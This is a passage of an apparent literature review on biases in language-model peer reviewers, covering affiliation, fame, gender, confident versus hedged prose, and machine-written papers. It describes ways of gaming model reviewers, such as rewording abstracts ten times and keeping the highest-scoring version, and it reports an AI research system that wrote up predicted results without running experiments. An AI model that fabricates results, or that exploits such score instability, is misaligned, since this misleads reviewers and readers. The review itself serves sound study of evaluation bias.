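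Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found almost no effect with two open models and 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average of 7.44 out of ten when they listed highly ranked institutions and 7.38 when they listed invented ones with modest names. Pixtral-Large gave 7.13 and 7.08. But the models' scores also barely varied with the quality of the paper. When they reviewed the text without figures, their average scores for clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances all fell between 7.0 and 7.2, while human averages ran from 3.4 to 6.8. The differences of 0.05 and 0.06 points between institutions may therefore not be negligible, because differences in quality moved the average by at most 0.2 points.

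All four economics reviewers gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals, without knowing where the papers had appeared. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also gave them 120 papers that language models had written from scratch. Most rated these about the same as papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of journals, or slightly lower. GPT-4o mini was the exception, rating them about 0.5 points above papers from the top 25 journals after an adjustment for length.

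The adjustment for length probably explains the exception. The generated papers averaged 1,427 words, compared with about 12,300 for the whole collection. Based on the length coefficients from the experiment on author names, GPT-4o mini gives a 12,300-word paper about 0.7 points more than an otherwise similar 1,400-word paper. Without the adjustment, its apparent preference for generated papers would probably disappear. The 0.5-point preference is an estimate for generated papers of normal length, and the experiment included hardly any papers like that.

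The five studies can be compared using figures calculated from their published results. These figures contrast stronger with weaker institutions and leave out the anonymous versions.

| Study | Papers | Models | Average advantage of the stronger institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 252, machine learning | 9 | 0.01 to 0.19 points out of 10, if each win was by one point |
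| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 330, economics | 4 | 0.09 to 0.16 points on a 6-point scale |
| Howell and colleagues | 10, several sciences | 1 | 1.0% of the editor's score, 0.6% of the reviewer's |
| Alharbi | 165, machine learning | 2 | 0.05 to 0.06 points out of 10 |
| Shen and colleagues | 200, transplantation | 5 | 2 more papers in 100 placed in the top two quartiles |

None of the advantages measured in points exceeds about 3% of the scale, so whether a study could detect such a small effect explains much of the disagreement. Counting wins across hundreds of comparisons per paper will detect a very slight bias, but sorting papers into four broad groups will usually miss it. The bias also varies by model. It was more than ten times larger in Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite than in Llama 3.1 8B, and the two studies that report no bias used only open models. GPT-4o mini, the only model that appears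 in three of the studies, favored the stronger institutions in all three.

### When a small difference changes the decision

A small average effect can change many decisions if many papers score near the acceptance threshold. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a threshold for each model using ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%, then counted how many decisions changed when they added an author and university to a paper that had neither. They report results for four models.

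| Model | Stronger university: lost acceptance | Stronger university: gained acceptance | Weaker university: lost acceptance | Weaker university: gained acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 19.0% | 7.1% | 23.0% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 6.3% | 23.8% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |

All four models accepted papers more often with a stronger university's name than with a weaker one's, by a net 6 to 13 percentage points. But a famous affiliation did not always help compared with anonymity. Both DeepSeek models accepted papers more often with no author line than with an affiliation, even one like MIT, while QwQ accepted papers more often when an affiliation was shown, even a weaker university.

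For Gemini, an average advantage of less than 0.2 points accompanied a gap of 13 percentage points in acceptance rates. Gemini gives whole-number scores, so many papers share the score at the threshold, and moving one of them by one point reverses the decision. The individual percentages in the table are less reliable than the gap between stronger and weaker universities, because the experiment had no placebo edit to show how many decisions would have changed anyway.

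The articles Howell and colleagues used were far from the threshold for rejection, since *PNAS* had already published them. As a reviewer, GPT-4o-mini recommended rejecting them only 6.7% of the time. Attributing them to a lesser-known university raised that rate by 0.5 percentage points (p = 0.045), but the increase is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The editor's rate of rejection without review barely changed. The abstract of the study's first version, *Prestige over Merit* (2025), reported a "significantly higher risk of rejection" for papers from low-prestige institutions, but the 2026 revision treats the lower quality scores as the solid finding and describes the effects on rejection as small and mostly fragile.

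The revision gives more prominence to a different comparison, between papers with any named author and anonymous ones. Naming the author cut the reviewer's rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. This estimate is less certain than it looks because only 500 of the reviewer's responses on this question were for anonymous papers, and about 41 of those recommended rejection. By a rough calculation, the rejection rate for anonymous papers has a standard error of more than one percentage point.

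Howell and colleagues expect the prestige penalty to persist, and perhaps grow, for papers closer to the threshold. That is plausible because a name can more easily tip a close decision. Most of the models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested also showed a slightly larger bias on rejected papers than on accepted ones. But nobody seems to have tested the idea directly, by giving one model papers at several known distances from its own threshold.

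### Fame, seniority and publication record

An author's reputation can matter more than the university's. In the economics experiment, a leading male economist's name raised GPT-4o mini's score by 0.39 points and Gemma's by 0.40, much more than MIT or Harvard did. Random names added almost nothing with Gemma and about 0.1 with GPT-4o mini, so most of the gain came from the economist's fame. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, gave famous economists no significant advantage.

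Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the effect of publication record by describing the same author as having either 100 publications at top venues or none. GPT-4o Mini scored the paper higher for the prolific author in 35% to 52% of cases, depending on the paper and university, and almost never scored it higher for the unpublished one. The effect was about as strong in QwQ but appeared in only 6% to 11% of cases in Ministral. Presenting the author as a senior researcher instead of an undergraduate also helped. Gemini favored the senior researcher in 40% to 48% of cases and the undergraduate in at most 6%. Most real authors fall between these extremes.

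A model may also be able to identify who wrote a paper without being told. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could correctly name who wrote six of the ten articles in their study, although it had no internet access and the journal had published the articles after its training data ended. Earlier versions of the papers, or press coverage of them, had entered the training data. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors. Papers that circulate widely before review are the easiest to recognize, and well-known authors probably write a disproportionate share of them.

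People seem to react to fame much more strongly than models do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Huber and colleagues sent one finance manuscript to 3,300 potential reviewers. Of those who saw only the name of its little-known author, 65.4% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 22.6% of those who saw the name of the other author, a Nobel laureate. The difference between the two names was about 43 points, far larger than for any model in the studies above. But the experiment used a single unpublished manuscript, and no study has yet given people and models the same papers under the same names.

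### Gender, race and what a model assumes about careers

The effects of gender are smaller and vary in direction. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, QwQ favored female authors in 18.0% of comparisons and male authors in 12.2% on accepted papers from MIT. Gemini favored male authors in 19.0% and female authors in 13.3% on rejected papers from the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. In the economics experiment, papers under random male and female names scored within 0.03 points of each other. Papers under the names of leading male economists scored 0.05 to 0.10 points higher than those under the names of leading female economists, but the design didn't ensure that the five women were as famous as the five men, so this gap may be another effect of fame.

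Howell and colleagues found that gender and race changed quality scores by 0.3% or less on average. The combination of gender and institution stood out even after correction for multiple tests. Relative to men at the same kind of institution, women fared worse at lesser-known universities than at famous ones, by 0.6% in the reviewer's quality score and 1.6 percentage points in its rejection rate. The study used only ten papers, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

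To find out where such effects might come from, Howell and colleagues ran a second test in which they asked a model to write 8,000 CVs. They gave it only a name, a university and a field for each, so any pattern in the careers reflects what the model assumes. CVs for researchers at the lesser-known universities listed 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer citations. These researchers' odds of having tenure, a permanent academic post, were about 26 times lower, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

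The model's assumptions also differed by gender and race. It assigned tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, compared with national figures of 53.7% and 40.8% for full-time teaching staff. It also assigned women 17% fewer publications than men, and Asian researchers 31% fewer than white researchers.

These assumptions only partly match the review scores. On the analysis's logarithmic scale, the publication gap for women was about a fifth as large as the gap for lesser-known universities, and so was the drop in the editor's quality score (0.2% against 1.0%). But Asian names, which had the largest racial gap in publications, had no drop in scores. The CVs also came from GPT-4.1 nano, not the OpenAI model that wrote the reviews. The test shows that models of this family have such associations, but not that the associations caused the lower scores.

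The gender and race effects may be weaker because developers train their models not to discriminate on these grounds but do not do the same for universities. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* cites supporting evidence from hiring, where a preference for prestigious degrees survived training that had reduced demographic bias. Such training may even overcorrect. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, asked models to play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South, while two small open models tended to choose the one from the Global North. The two groups of models differ in size and training data as well as in safety training, so the cause remains uncertain.

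A simpler explanation is that a first name like "Olivia" is a weak cue because it doesn't seem relevant to research, whereas an affiliation like "MIT" does. Both explanations could be right. Testing the same model before and after safety training could separate them.

### Evidence from newer models

None of the experiments on affiliation in paper reviews used a current frontier model. The models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and most are small or low-cost versions. Newer models might have more or less of this bias, and the closest evidence about them comes from other tasks.

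Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing quality of four short documents, none of them a research paper. He ran the test in October 2026 and changed only the name in the filename. On average, Claude and Gemini scored "Chen" about 0.05 points out of ten below "Sergey", and GPT scored them the same. Some individual documents showed larger differences. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for an answer to an exam question and 0.35 points less for an extract from a book. An average near zero may therefore mean that a model's reactions to names cancel out across documents, which would also make gender and race effects look smaller than they are for any one author.

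*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommend papers. When the experimenters altered only signs of authority, such as the authors' affiliation or the place of publication, 39.2% of the recommendations changed, and the changes tended to favor prestige. The frontier models were also susceptible, but less so than the small open ones. The prestige of the journal or conference had more influence than that of the authors' institution.

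Neither result carries over directly to peer review. The recommending models did not have the full text, and a reviewer with the whole manuscript has less need for shortcuts. A submission also has no publication venue yet. But sensitivity to status has clearly not disappeared from newer models. Repeating Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment on a few current models would settle the question with fairly little effort.

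### Can an affiliation ever count as evidence?

Affiliations carry some information about research. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Laband and Piette, who found that economics journals accepted more papers from authors with ties to the editor. Those papers later collected more citations, even though accepting them looks like favoritism. A reviewer usually can't check whether the authors collected their data as described or ran every experiment they report, so the reviewer might reasonably trust an established laboratory more.

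Howell and colleagues reply that the manuscripts in their experiment were identical, so the university's name could not provide any information about the work. They also say that their model judged each paper alone and could accept any number, so the argument that an editor with few slots might sensibly favor a strong laboratory does not apply.

The first reply is weaker than it seems. The name was uninformative only because the experimenters had assigned it at random, which the model couldn't know. A reviewer using affiliation as evidence about real papers would have behaved the same way. The experiments show that models rely on affiliation, but they can't show that it is useless as evidence. The better objection, given earlier, is that a venue asks reviewers to judge the manuscript. If a reviewer doubts that a small university could have trained the model a paper describes, the fair response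 is to ask for the training records, which any author can supply.

The reviews that Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected contain little careful reasoning to justify using affiliation. Gemini wrote that a paper from Midlands State University "may raise questions about resources and reproducibility" and gave it a 6, but gave the same paper a 7 when it was attributed to MIT. QwQ sometimes noted that an author's university should not affect the review, yet scored the paper a point lower than under a famous university's name. In a few cases it favored the less famous university instead, speculating that a paper from Savannah State might be the authors' first submission to a top venue and scoring it higher than under MIT.

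QwQ's reasoning in a review of a theoretical paper also included the claim that an author from MIT was "more likely to be rigorous". Reviewers have the least reason to rely on affiliation when judging theoretical results, because they can check a proof by reading it.

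## Do polished prose, length and positive framing raise scores?

Authors can change their prose much more easily than they can change their university, and some of the resulting gain in score is legitimate. A clearer paper deserves a higher presentation score, but not a higher soundness score for the same research.

### Polishing human papers with a model

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model rephrase human-written ICLR papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content the same. Their reviewing system, built on DeepSeek-R1, simulates three reviewers and an area chair and averages their scores. When the model rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of ten, just short of the 6 the system required for acceptance.

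The controls in this test were weak. The study's 100 human papers averaged 5.94 before polishing, so the polished ones started below average. If Li and colleagues chose them because they had scored badly, part of the rise would have appeared on a second scoring even without polishing. They report no unedited control group and don't say how many papers they polished. Scores did rise with the share of text rephrased, which chance alone would not explain. But the system gave only an overall rating, so the gain could have come from presentation, soundness or both.

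The reviewer scored 100 model-written papers about 0.28 points higher than the 100 human papers on the same topics. To find out what the reviewer was responding to, Li and colleagues measured features of the language in all 200 papers and correlated each feature with the scores.

| Feature | Human papers | Machine-written papers | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
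| Words per sentence | 11.8 | 9.3 | −0.14 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 11.5 | 13.3 | 0.19 |
| Share of subordinate clauses | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

Polishing made the human papers more like the machine-written ones in length, vocabulary and reading grade, but not in sentence structure. Shorter papers and those with a more varied vocabulary tended to score higher, but these correlations can't show that the reviewer favors either feature. Half the papers were machine-written, and that half scored higher, so any feature that distinguishes the two halves will correlate with the score. The features are also correlated with each other. For example, a longer text repeats more of its words, which lowers its share of distinct words.

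Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, avoided mixing human and machine papers by using 99,277 articles from the UK's 2021 assessment of university research. ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract, and in 23 of 34 fields they gave significantly higher scores to articles whose abstracts were harder to read. Experts' scores rose with difficulty in only nine fields and fell in six, including several humanities subjects. In engineering, the correlation between reading difficulty and score was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.07 for the experts.

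Part of that gap comes from the data. The assessment's organizers destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article its department's average. This rough measure weakens any correlation but would not turn a positive one negative, so the disagreement in the humanities looks real. An experiment is needed to determine whether complex wording causes ChatGPT's higher scores.

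### Fluent English and confident claims

The most informative experiment is in *Style over Substance?* by Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), the group that tested university affiliations. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 anonymized ICLR 2026 papers in four ways. Two versions imitated native and non-native English, and two expressed high and low confidence. The non-native versions were grammatical but used a narrower vocabulary and fewer stock academic phrases. Six models then reviewed each version and scored its soundness, significance, evidence and clarity separately.

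Fluency mainly affected the clarity mark, as it should. Four of the six reviewers gave the native version a higher clarity mark significantly more often than the non-native one. The other three marks barely changed, and no reviewer's overall rating showed a significant preference for either version. The test could have detected such a preference, because when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to give weight to linguistic style, it scored the native version higher for 27% of papers and the non-native version higher for 4%.

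All six reviewers gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, though the research was the same. The overall ratings, out of ten, were also higher.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Mean: original | Mean: confident | Mean: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
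| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

With the acceptance threshold at 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Its scores were also closer to human reviewers' scores than any other model's were, and closer than one human's scores were to the others'. A model can therefore agree closely with human reviewers and still favor confident writing.

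The scores of the original papers show that the reviewers mainly penalized hedging. Every reviewer scored the hedged version below the original, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident version significantly above it. Claude and Gemini scored the confident version significantly below the original, perhaps because the rewriting also removed references to appendices, which can reassure a reviewer. A further test on three of the models supports this reading. Adding words such as "may" and "suggests" to the confident versions lowered scores from all three, while removing words such as "clearly" significantly changed only Claude's scores.

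A lower soundness score for a hedged conclusion is hard to justify, because a cautious claim needs less evidence than a bold one. With the same experiments, the hedged paper should do at least as well. The strongest argument for the models' lower scores is that the hedged versions were extreme. They had 13.6 hedging words per thousand, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and some of these changed what the authors said they had done. In one sample passage, "evaluate" became "attempt to assess", and a reviewer might fairly wonder whether the attempt succeeded. The hedged versions also scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency with the original, at 0.895 when the others scored at least 0.963, although about half of that gap disappeared when the check ignored hedging and emphatic words. Some of the penalty may therefore be fair, and a test that hedged only the conclusions, at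 a rate found in real papers, would show how much.

### Ten tries at the same abstract

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, edited only the abstracts of 300 papers from ICLR 2024. They tried six kinds of edit: using more technical vocabulary and complex sentences, adding detail, exaggerating claims, moving the main finding to a prominent place, stressing the work's social value, and stressing how hard the work was to do. Seven reviewing systems scored the edited papers.

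A single edit lowered the average score in 36 of the 42 combinations of edit and reviewer, by up to 0.22 points, and raised it by no more than 0.01 in the other six. Complex vocabulary and sentences lowered the average for five of the seven reviewers, although ChatGPT's scores in the UK data rose with complexity. The two studies used different reviewers, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show why the correlation is a poor guide for authors.

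Chen and colleagues raised review scores by repeatedly rewording abstracts. Their tool, SCOPE, writes up to ten versions of an abstract, using each version's score to choose the next kind of edit, and keeps the highest-scoring one. On 93 papers, average scores from three reviewers rose by 0.69, 0.74 and 0.89 points. After only one try, the average changes were −0.06, +0.20 and −0.10 points.

Keeping the best of ten rewordings produces a gain even if the average edit doesn't help. Suppose each rewording independently has a 20% chance of raising the score by a point, a 25% chance of lowering it by a point, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average edit then lowers the score by 0.05 points. But the chance that at least one of ten raises the score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the best version gains about 0.89 points on average. In the experiment, a rival search that only paraphrased the abstract,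 with none of the six persuasive strategies, gained 0.36, 0.56 and 0.74 points with the same three reviewers. Rewording an abstract ten times and keeping the highest-scoring version therefore produced, on average, well over half of SCOPE's gain.

Chen and colleagues also found that edits raised initially low scores and lowered initially high ones in 41 of the 42 combinations. They argue that this cannot be chance, because they had turned off the randomness in the reviewers' output. But that setting guarantees only that the same text gets the same score. A slightly different abstract may still score differently, and a paper whose first wording happened to score badly will tend to do better with almost any other. The pattern appeared for nearly every kind of edit, which fits this explanation, and a placebo edit would test it.

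To check that the edits preserved the science, the study showed people with master's or doctoral degrees six pairs of abstracts, one for each kind of edit. The 21 valid respondents said that both versions conveyed the same core content in 88.9% of their answers. One pair per kind of edit is very little evidence about hundreds of edited abstracts. One kind of edit also followed an instruction to "exaggerate contribution, impact and novelty", and lowering the score of an exaggerated abstract is appropriate for a reviewer. The study is best read as evidence that scores are unstable under small changes of wording, and that an author who can query the reviewer can exploit this.

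### Longer papers and longer abstracts

Models that compare chatbot answers are known to favor longer ones (Cai and colleagues, 2025, cited by Li and colleagues). In *LLM-REVal*, the machine-written papers scored higher although they were 17% shorter than the human ones. This doesn't show that brevity helps, because the two groups differed in many other ways. In the economics experiment described earlier, GPT-4o mini gave longer papers higher scores, but a longer economics paper usually contains more analysis.

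The link between abstract length and score varies by field. In the UK data, longer abstracts got higher ChatGPT scores in 22 fields and lower ones in seven. The correlation was 0.22 in history and −0.31 in clinical medicine. Kousha and Thelwall point out that journals in clinical medicine often impose a fixed structure and a strict word limit. Length there may indicate the kind of article or journal. The departmental averages of the experts' scores rose with abstract length in three fields and fell in 12.

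Chen and colleagues came closest to testing length with an edit that added detail. It lowered each of the seven reviewers' average scores by between 0.01 and 0.12 points. But the edit lengthened only the abstract, and it changed the content slightly by adding background and spelling out assumptions. Li and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models gave inflated scores to papers with little substantive content, sometimes rating an incomplete paper above the full one. Neither result shows how scores change when a whole manuscript grows or shrinks while its claims and results stay fixed. A proper test would have a model condense and pad the same papers to several lengths, and have people confirm that no substance was added or lost.

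### Papers that bring bad news

Framing may matter more than polish. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised papers in response to a model's reviews and kept only the revisions that improved the reviews. They kept 49% of the revisions that included a new account of the paper's relation to earlier work, compared with 28% of those that included local polishing. Each revision combined several edits, so these percentages only roughly indicate the effect of any one edit.

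Li and colleagues suspected that model reviewers give lower scores to papers on risks, bias, attacks and other failures. They got the idea from the 5% of their human papers that the reviewing system still rejected after five rounds of revision. To test it, they counted words such as "risk", "bias", "flaw" and "vulnerable" in the abstracts. Human papers with more of these words got lower scores, but machine-written papers with more of them got higher scores. The machine-written abstracts sounded positive however many negative words they contained. Li and colleagues conclude that the reviewer penalizes a negative framing of these subjects and rewards a positive one.

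The evidence for this is only correlational. Human papers full of such words are often audits or critiques, while a machine-written abstract may mention a flaw in earlier methods mainly to introduce its own solution. A reviewer might prefer a new method to a critique regardless of tone. The word list also includes ordinary technical terms such as "gap", "sparsity" and "sensitivity". The claim that people valued the rejected papers is also weakly supported, since their real ICLR reviewers gave them about 5 out of 10 and the conference accepted one of them.

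When Chen and colleagues edited abstracts to emphasize safety, reliability or social good, the average score fell by 0.06 to 0.15 points with six of the seven reviewers and hardly moved with the other. Stressing a paper's benefits therefore does not seem to raise scores by itself. But the edit added praise without turning bad news into good, so it doesn't answer the question Li and colleagues raised. Answering it would take pairs of abstracts that report the same failure, one presenting it as a danger and the other as an opportunity to build something better.

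### What happens when authors admit a limitation

When authors disclose weaknesses in their own work, model reviewers seem to repeat them. In 2024 research that Li and colleagues cite, models' reviews matched authors' disclosed limitations 4.5 times as consistently as human reviews did. Copying a weakness from the text may be easier for a model than discovering one.

Yang and colleagues reframed a paper, in part by adding limitations of their choosing, and the model reviewer's score rose from 3 to 6 without any new experiment. Three of the six original criticisms were missing from the new review, and the two weaknesses it added corresponded to points the paper had volunteered. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, and the other changes in framing may have produced much of the gain. Still, it suggests that an author can distract a reviewer from a serious limitation by disclosing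 a lesser one.

A reviewer may also repeat a limitation without lowering the paper's rating. To measure the effect of disclosing limitations, an experimenter would have to delete the limitations section from some papers, add one to others, and compare the ratings. Yang and colleagues removed self-deprecating remarks in 45% of the rounds that first improved a paper, but nearly always alongside other edits, so the effect of that change alone is unknown.

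The hedging experiment is the strongest evidence that candor lowers scores, because it compared versions of the same paper. Authors who expect a model reviewer have a reason to write "shows" where "suggests" would be accurate, and perhaps to admit minor faults while keeping quiet about serious ones. Most machine-learning authors should feel little temptation to drop hedges, since their papers contain few and removing more seldom raised the score. The pressure is greater on people whose work calls for caution, such as researchers who study AI risks. They report failures and often write about dangers that are uncertain or haven't happened yet, so an honest paper has to hedge. A model reviewer that marked such papers down would favor authors who overstate a danger or present it as already solved.

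### Writing in a second language

The evidence so far is mildly reassuring for authors who write in a second language, who might lose most from a reviewer that responds to style. None of the six reviewers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment significantly preferred native English in its overall rating, and in the experiment with damaged papers described earlier, GPT-4o barely lowered its scores for typos and disorganized text. Human reviewers may be more biased against non-native English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, which found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native.

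This result is only partly reassuring, because the non-native versions were imitations written by a model and lacked the errors that real authors make. The native versions also contained slightly more hedging words (2.3 per thousand against 1.5), so a penalty for hedging could have hidden a small advantage for fluent English. Native and second-language writers differ in how they express certainty, and an author who hedges heavily out of habit or training would lose points for it.

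Polishing with a model could remove much of this disadvantage, and most conferences allow it. If the gain reported in *LLM-REVal* is real, second-language authors can get it as easily as anyone else, and authors who write without a model's help would be at a disadvantage, whatever their first language.

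## Do language-model reviewers score machine-written papers above human-written ones?

When a language model polishes a paper, the research is still a person's, but software can now also produce an entire paper, from the idea to the finished manuscript. The evidence on how model reviewers treat such papers seems to conflict. In a simulated conference, they scored machine-written papers above human-written ones, but at real conferences, papers containing machine-written text get lower scores.

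Some of the conflict comes from mixing up two questions. One is whether a model gives machine-written papers higher scores than it gives human-written papers. The other is whether it treats machine-written papers more kindly than people do. If people rate machine papers two points below human papers and a model rates them one point below, the model still prefers the human papers, but it is kinder to the machine papers than people are. This relative kindness is a difference between two differences:

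relative kindness = (model score − human score, for machine papers) − (model score − human score, for human papers)

It amounts to bias only if the human scores are a fair standard.

### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, the source of the polishing test described earlier, Li and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. They gave each paper's keywords to a research system built on two DeepSeek models. The system searched the literature, picked an idea, planned experiments and wrote a paper in ICLR's format. The DeepSeek-R1 reviewing system from the polishing test then scored all 200 papers, and its simulated reviewers could revise their scores after a simulated author reply.

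The machine paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human paper in 26%, with ties in the rest. The system accepted 78% of the machine papers and 49% of the human ones. The gap in acceptances was this large because the average scores, though only 0.28 points apart, fell on either side of the acceptance threshold of 6. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the papers on three of the topics and also gave the machine papers higher scores, by 0.18 and 0.35 points respectively.

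To save time and avoid coding failures, Li and colleagues had the research system predict its experimental results and write them up without running any experiments. A conference that knew this would reject all 100 machine papers, but the reviewer had to take the numbers as reported. Invented results can be cleaner than the real ones that human authors had to report. Some of the 0.28 points may therefore reflect a reasonable response to better-looking results rather than a preference for machine prose.

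To see whether people shared the model's preference, Li and colleagues showed annotators 15 of the pairs without saying which paper was machine-written. Two annotators judged each pair, giving 30 judgments, of which 17 (56.7%) favored the human paper and 10 (33.3%) favored the machine paper. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Six of the 13 annotators had never reviewed a paper, and three were co-authors of the study.

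A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, where the machine paper led by about 0.8 points. If the model reviewer were unbiased but noisy, the largest gaps would tend to be its largest errors, and people would disagree with it most often on those pairs. The check shows that the reviewer's strongest preferences were unreliable, but testing whether the average gap of 0.28 points was a mistake would have required a random sample of pairs. Li and colleagues also removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide which paper was which, which probably made those papers look worse and pushed the annotators toward agreeing with the model.

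### Revising and resubmitting

DeepSeek-V3 used the reviews to revise papers that missed the threshold, and the system scored them again, for up to six rounds in all. The second round contained 22 machine papers and the 35 rejected human papers whose source files were available. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for the machine papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for the human ones. By the third round the system had accepted every machine paper, while 5% of the human papers were still below the threshold after the sixth.

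Papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when scored again, so some of the improvement would have happened without revision. Scores from models that had no part in choosing the papers give a rough idea of how much. After revision, the average score of papers that DeepSeek-R1 had scored low rose by 0.30 points from DeepSeek, 0.10 from ChatGPT-4o, 0.19 from Qwen3 and not at all from Gemini. The other models' average gain was about a third of DeepSeek's. The rest of DeepSeek's gain came either from chance or from tailoring the papers to its criticisms. Two co-authors who checked the revised machine-written papers by hand judged that fewer than half of the problems that rewriting could fix had improved.

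The difference between the two groups' final outcomes is also weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks. The human group was larger and started further below the threshold, so more of its papers were likely to stay below it.

### Machine papers with real experiments

*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with machine papers from two other sources and found the opposite. It used 143 papers from FARS, a system that runs its own experiments and writes them up, and 247 submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written by AI. It paired each with a human paper that addressed the same research problem and made the same type of contribution. Counting each tie as half, the automatic reviewer CycleReviewer rated the human paper higher in 68.5% of pairs, and the AI Scientist project's automatic reviewer did so in 61.5%.

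All the human papers had appeared at leading venues, so a good reviewer should have preferred them far more often than that. The machine papers also had measurable defects. They more often contained tables and sections that the rest of the paper never referred to, and more often cited earlier work without relating it to anything else. The first defect alone was enough to identify the machine paper in 90.5% of pairs. The two reviewers may have missed such problems because they are generally poor at telling good papers from bad, or a bias toward machine text may have partly offset the problems they noticed. The pairs have no human scores that could distinguish these explanations.

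Together with *LLM-REVal*, this comparison shows that model reviewers don't always prefer machine papers. The human papers here were stronger than those in *LLM-REVal*, which included ordinary submissions, and many of the machine papers reported experiments that had actually been run. The reviewing models also differed. Human reviewers sometimes sense when results are too tidy. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) quotes one who suspected that in a machine paper "only the positive results were cherry-picked for presentation".

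### Real papers and real reviews

Sharma and colleagues studied what happened when reviewers used models on real submissions. They estimated how much of each text a model had written by comparing its word frequencies with those typical of people and of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They counted a paper or review as assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. By this rule, 26.65% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were assisted, but only 3.31% of papers. The table gives average ratings for ICLR 2024 and 2025 together.

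| | Human reviews | Assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |
| Difference | −0.97 | −0.59 | 0.38 |

Both kinds of review rated assisted papers lower than unassisted ones. But assisted reviews rated assisted papers 0.63 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and unassisted papers only 0.25 points higher. The difference between these figures is the relative kindness defined above. The regression described earlier, which adjusts for research area, gives nearly the same figures, 0.629 and 0.253, and their difference is the coefficient β₃, 0.376.

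The figure fell to 0.096 in the comparison of reviews of the same paper. Sharma and colleagues say assisted reviews appear to favor assisted papers because these reviews are lenient toward weak papers in general, and assisted papers are more often weak.

They measured quality by the single set-aside human rating described earlier. Among papers rated 3 or lower, assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points above human ones, and the gap was near zero for better papers. Of the assisted papers in this analysis, 52% fell into that lowest band, compared with 27.5% of the unassisted ones. Leniency toward weak papers would therefore favor assisted papers by about (0.52 − 0.275) × 0.45, or 0.11 points, even if reviewers didn't care who had written the paper. That is close to the 0.096 they observed.

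The same calculation shows that leniency can't account for most of the original 0.376. Comparing two reviews of one paper doesn't remove leniency toward weak papers, because a weak paper still gets a higher score from the lenient reviewer. The drop from 0.376 to 0.096 must come from differences between papers, or from restricting the analysis to papers with both kinds of review. Perhaps the worst assisted papers were so obviously bad that every reviewer dismissed them in a few lines without a model's help. Those papers would lower the average human score for assisted papers but be excluded from the same-paper comparison.

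### How firm is the result?

The 0.096 estimate is rough because the analysis by quality band included only 333 assisted papers. If the gap between assisted and human reviews of a paper has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.26, which is compatible with both no favoritism and favoritism of a quarter of a point. The reported p-value of 0.058 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12.

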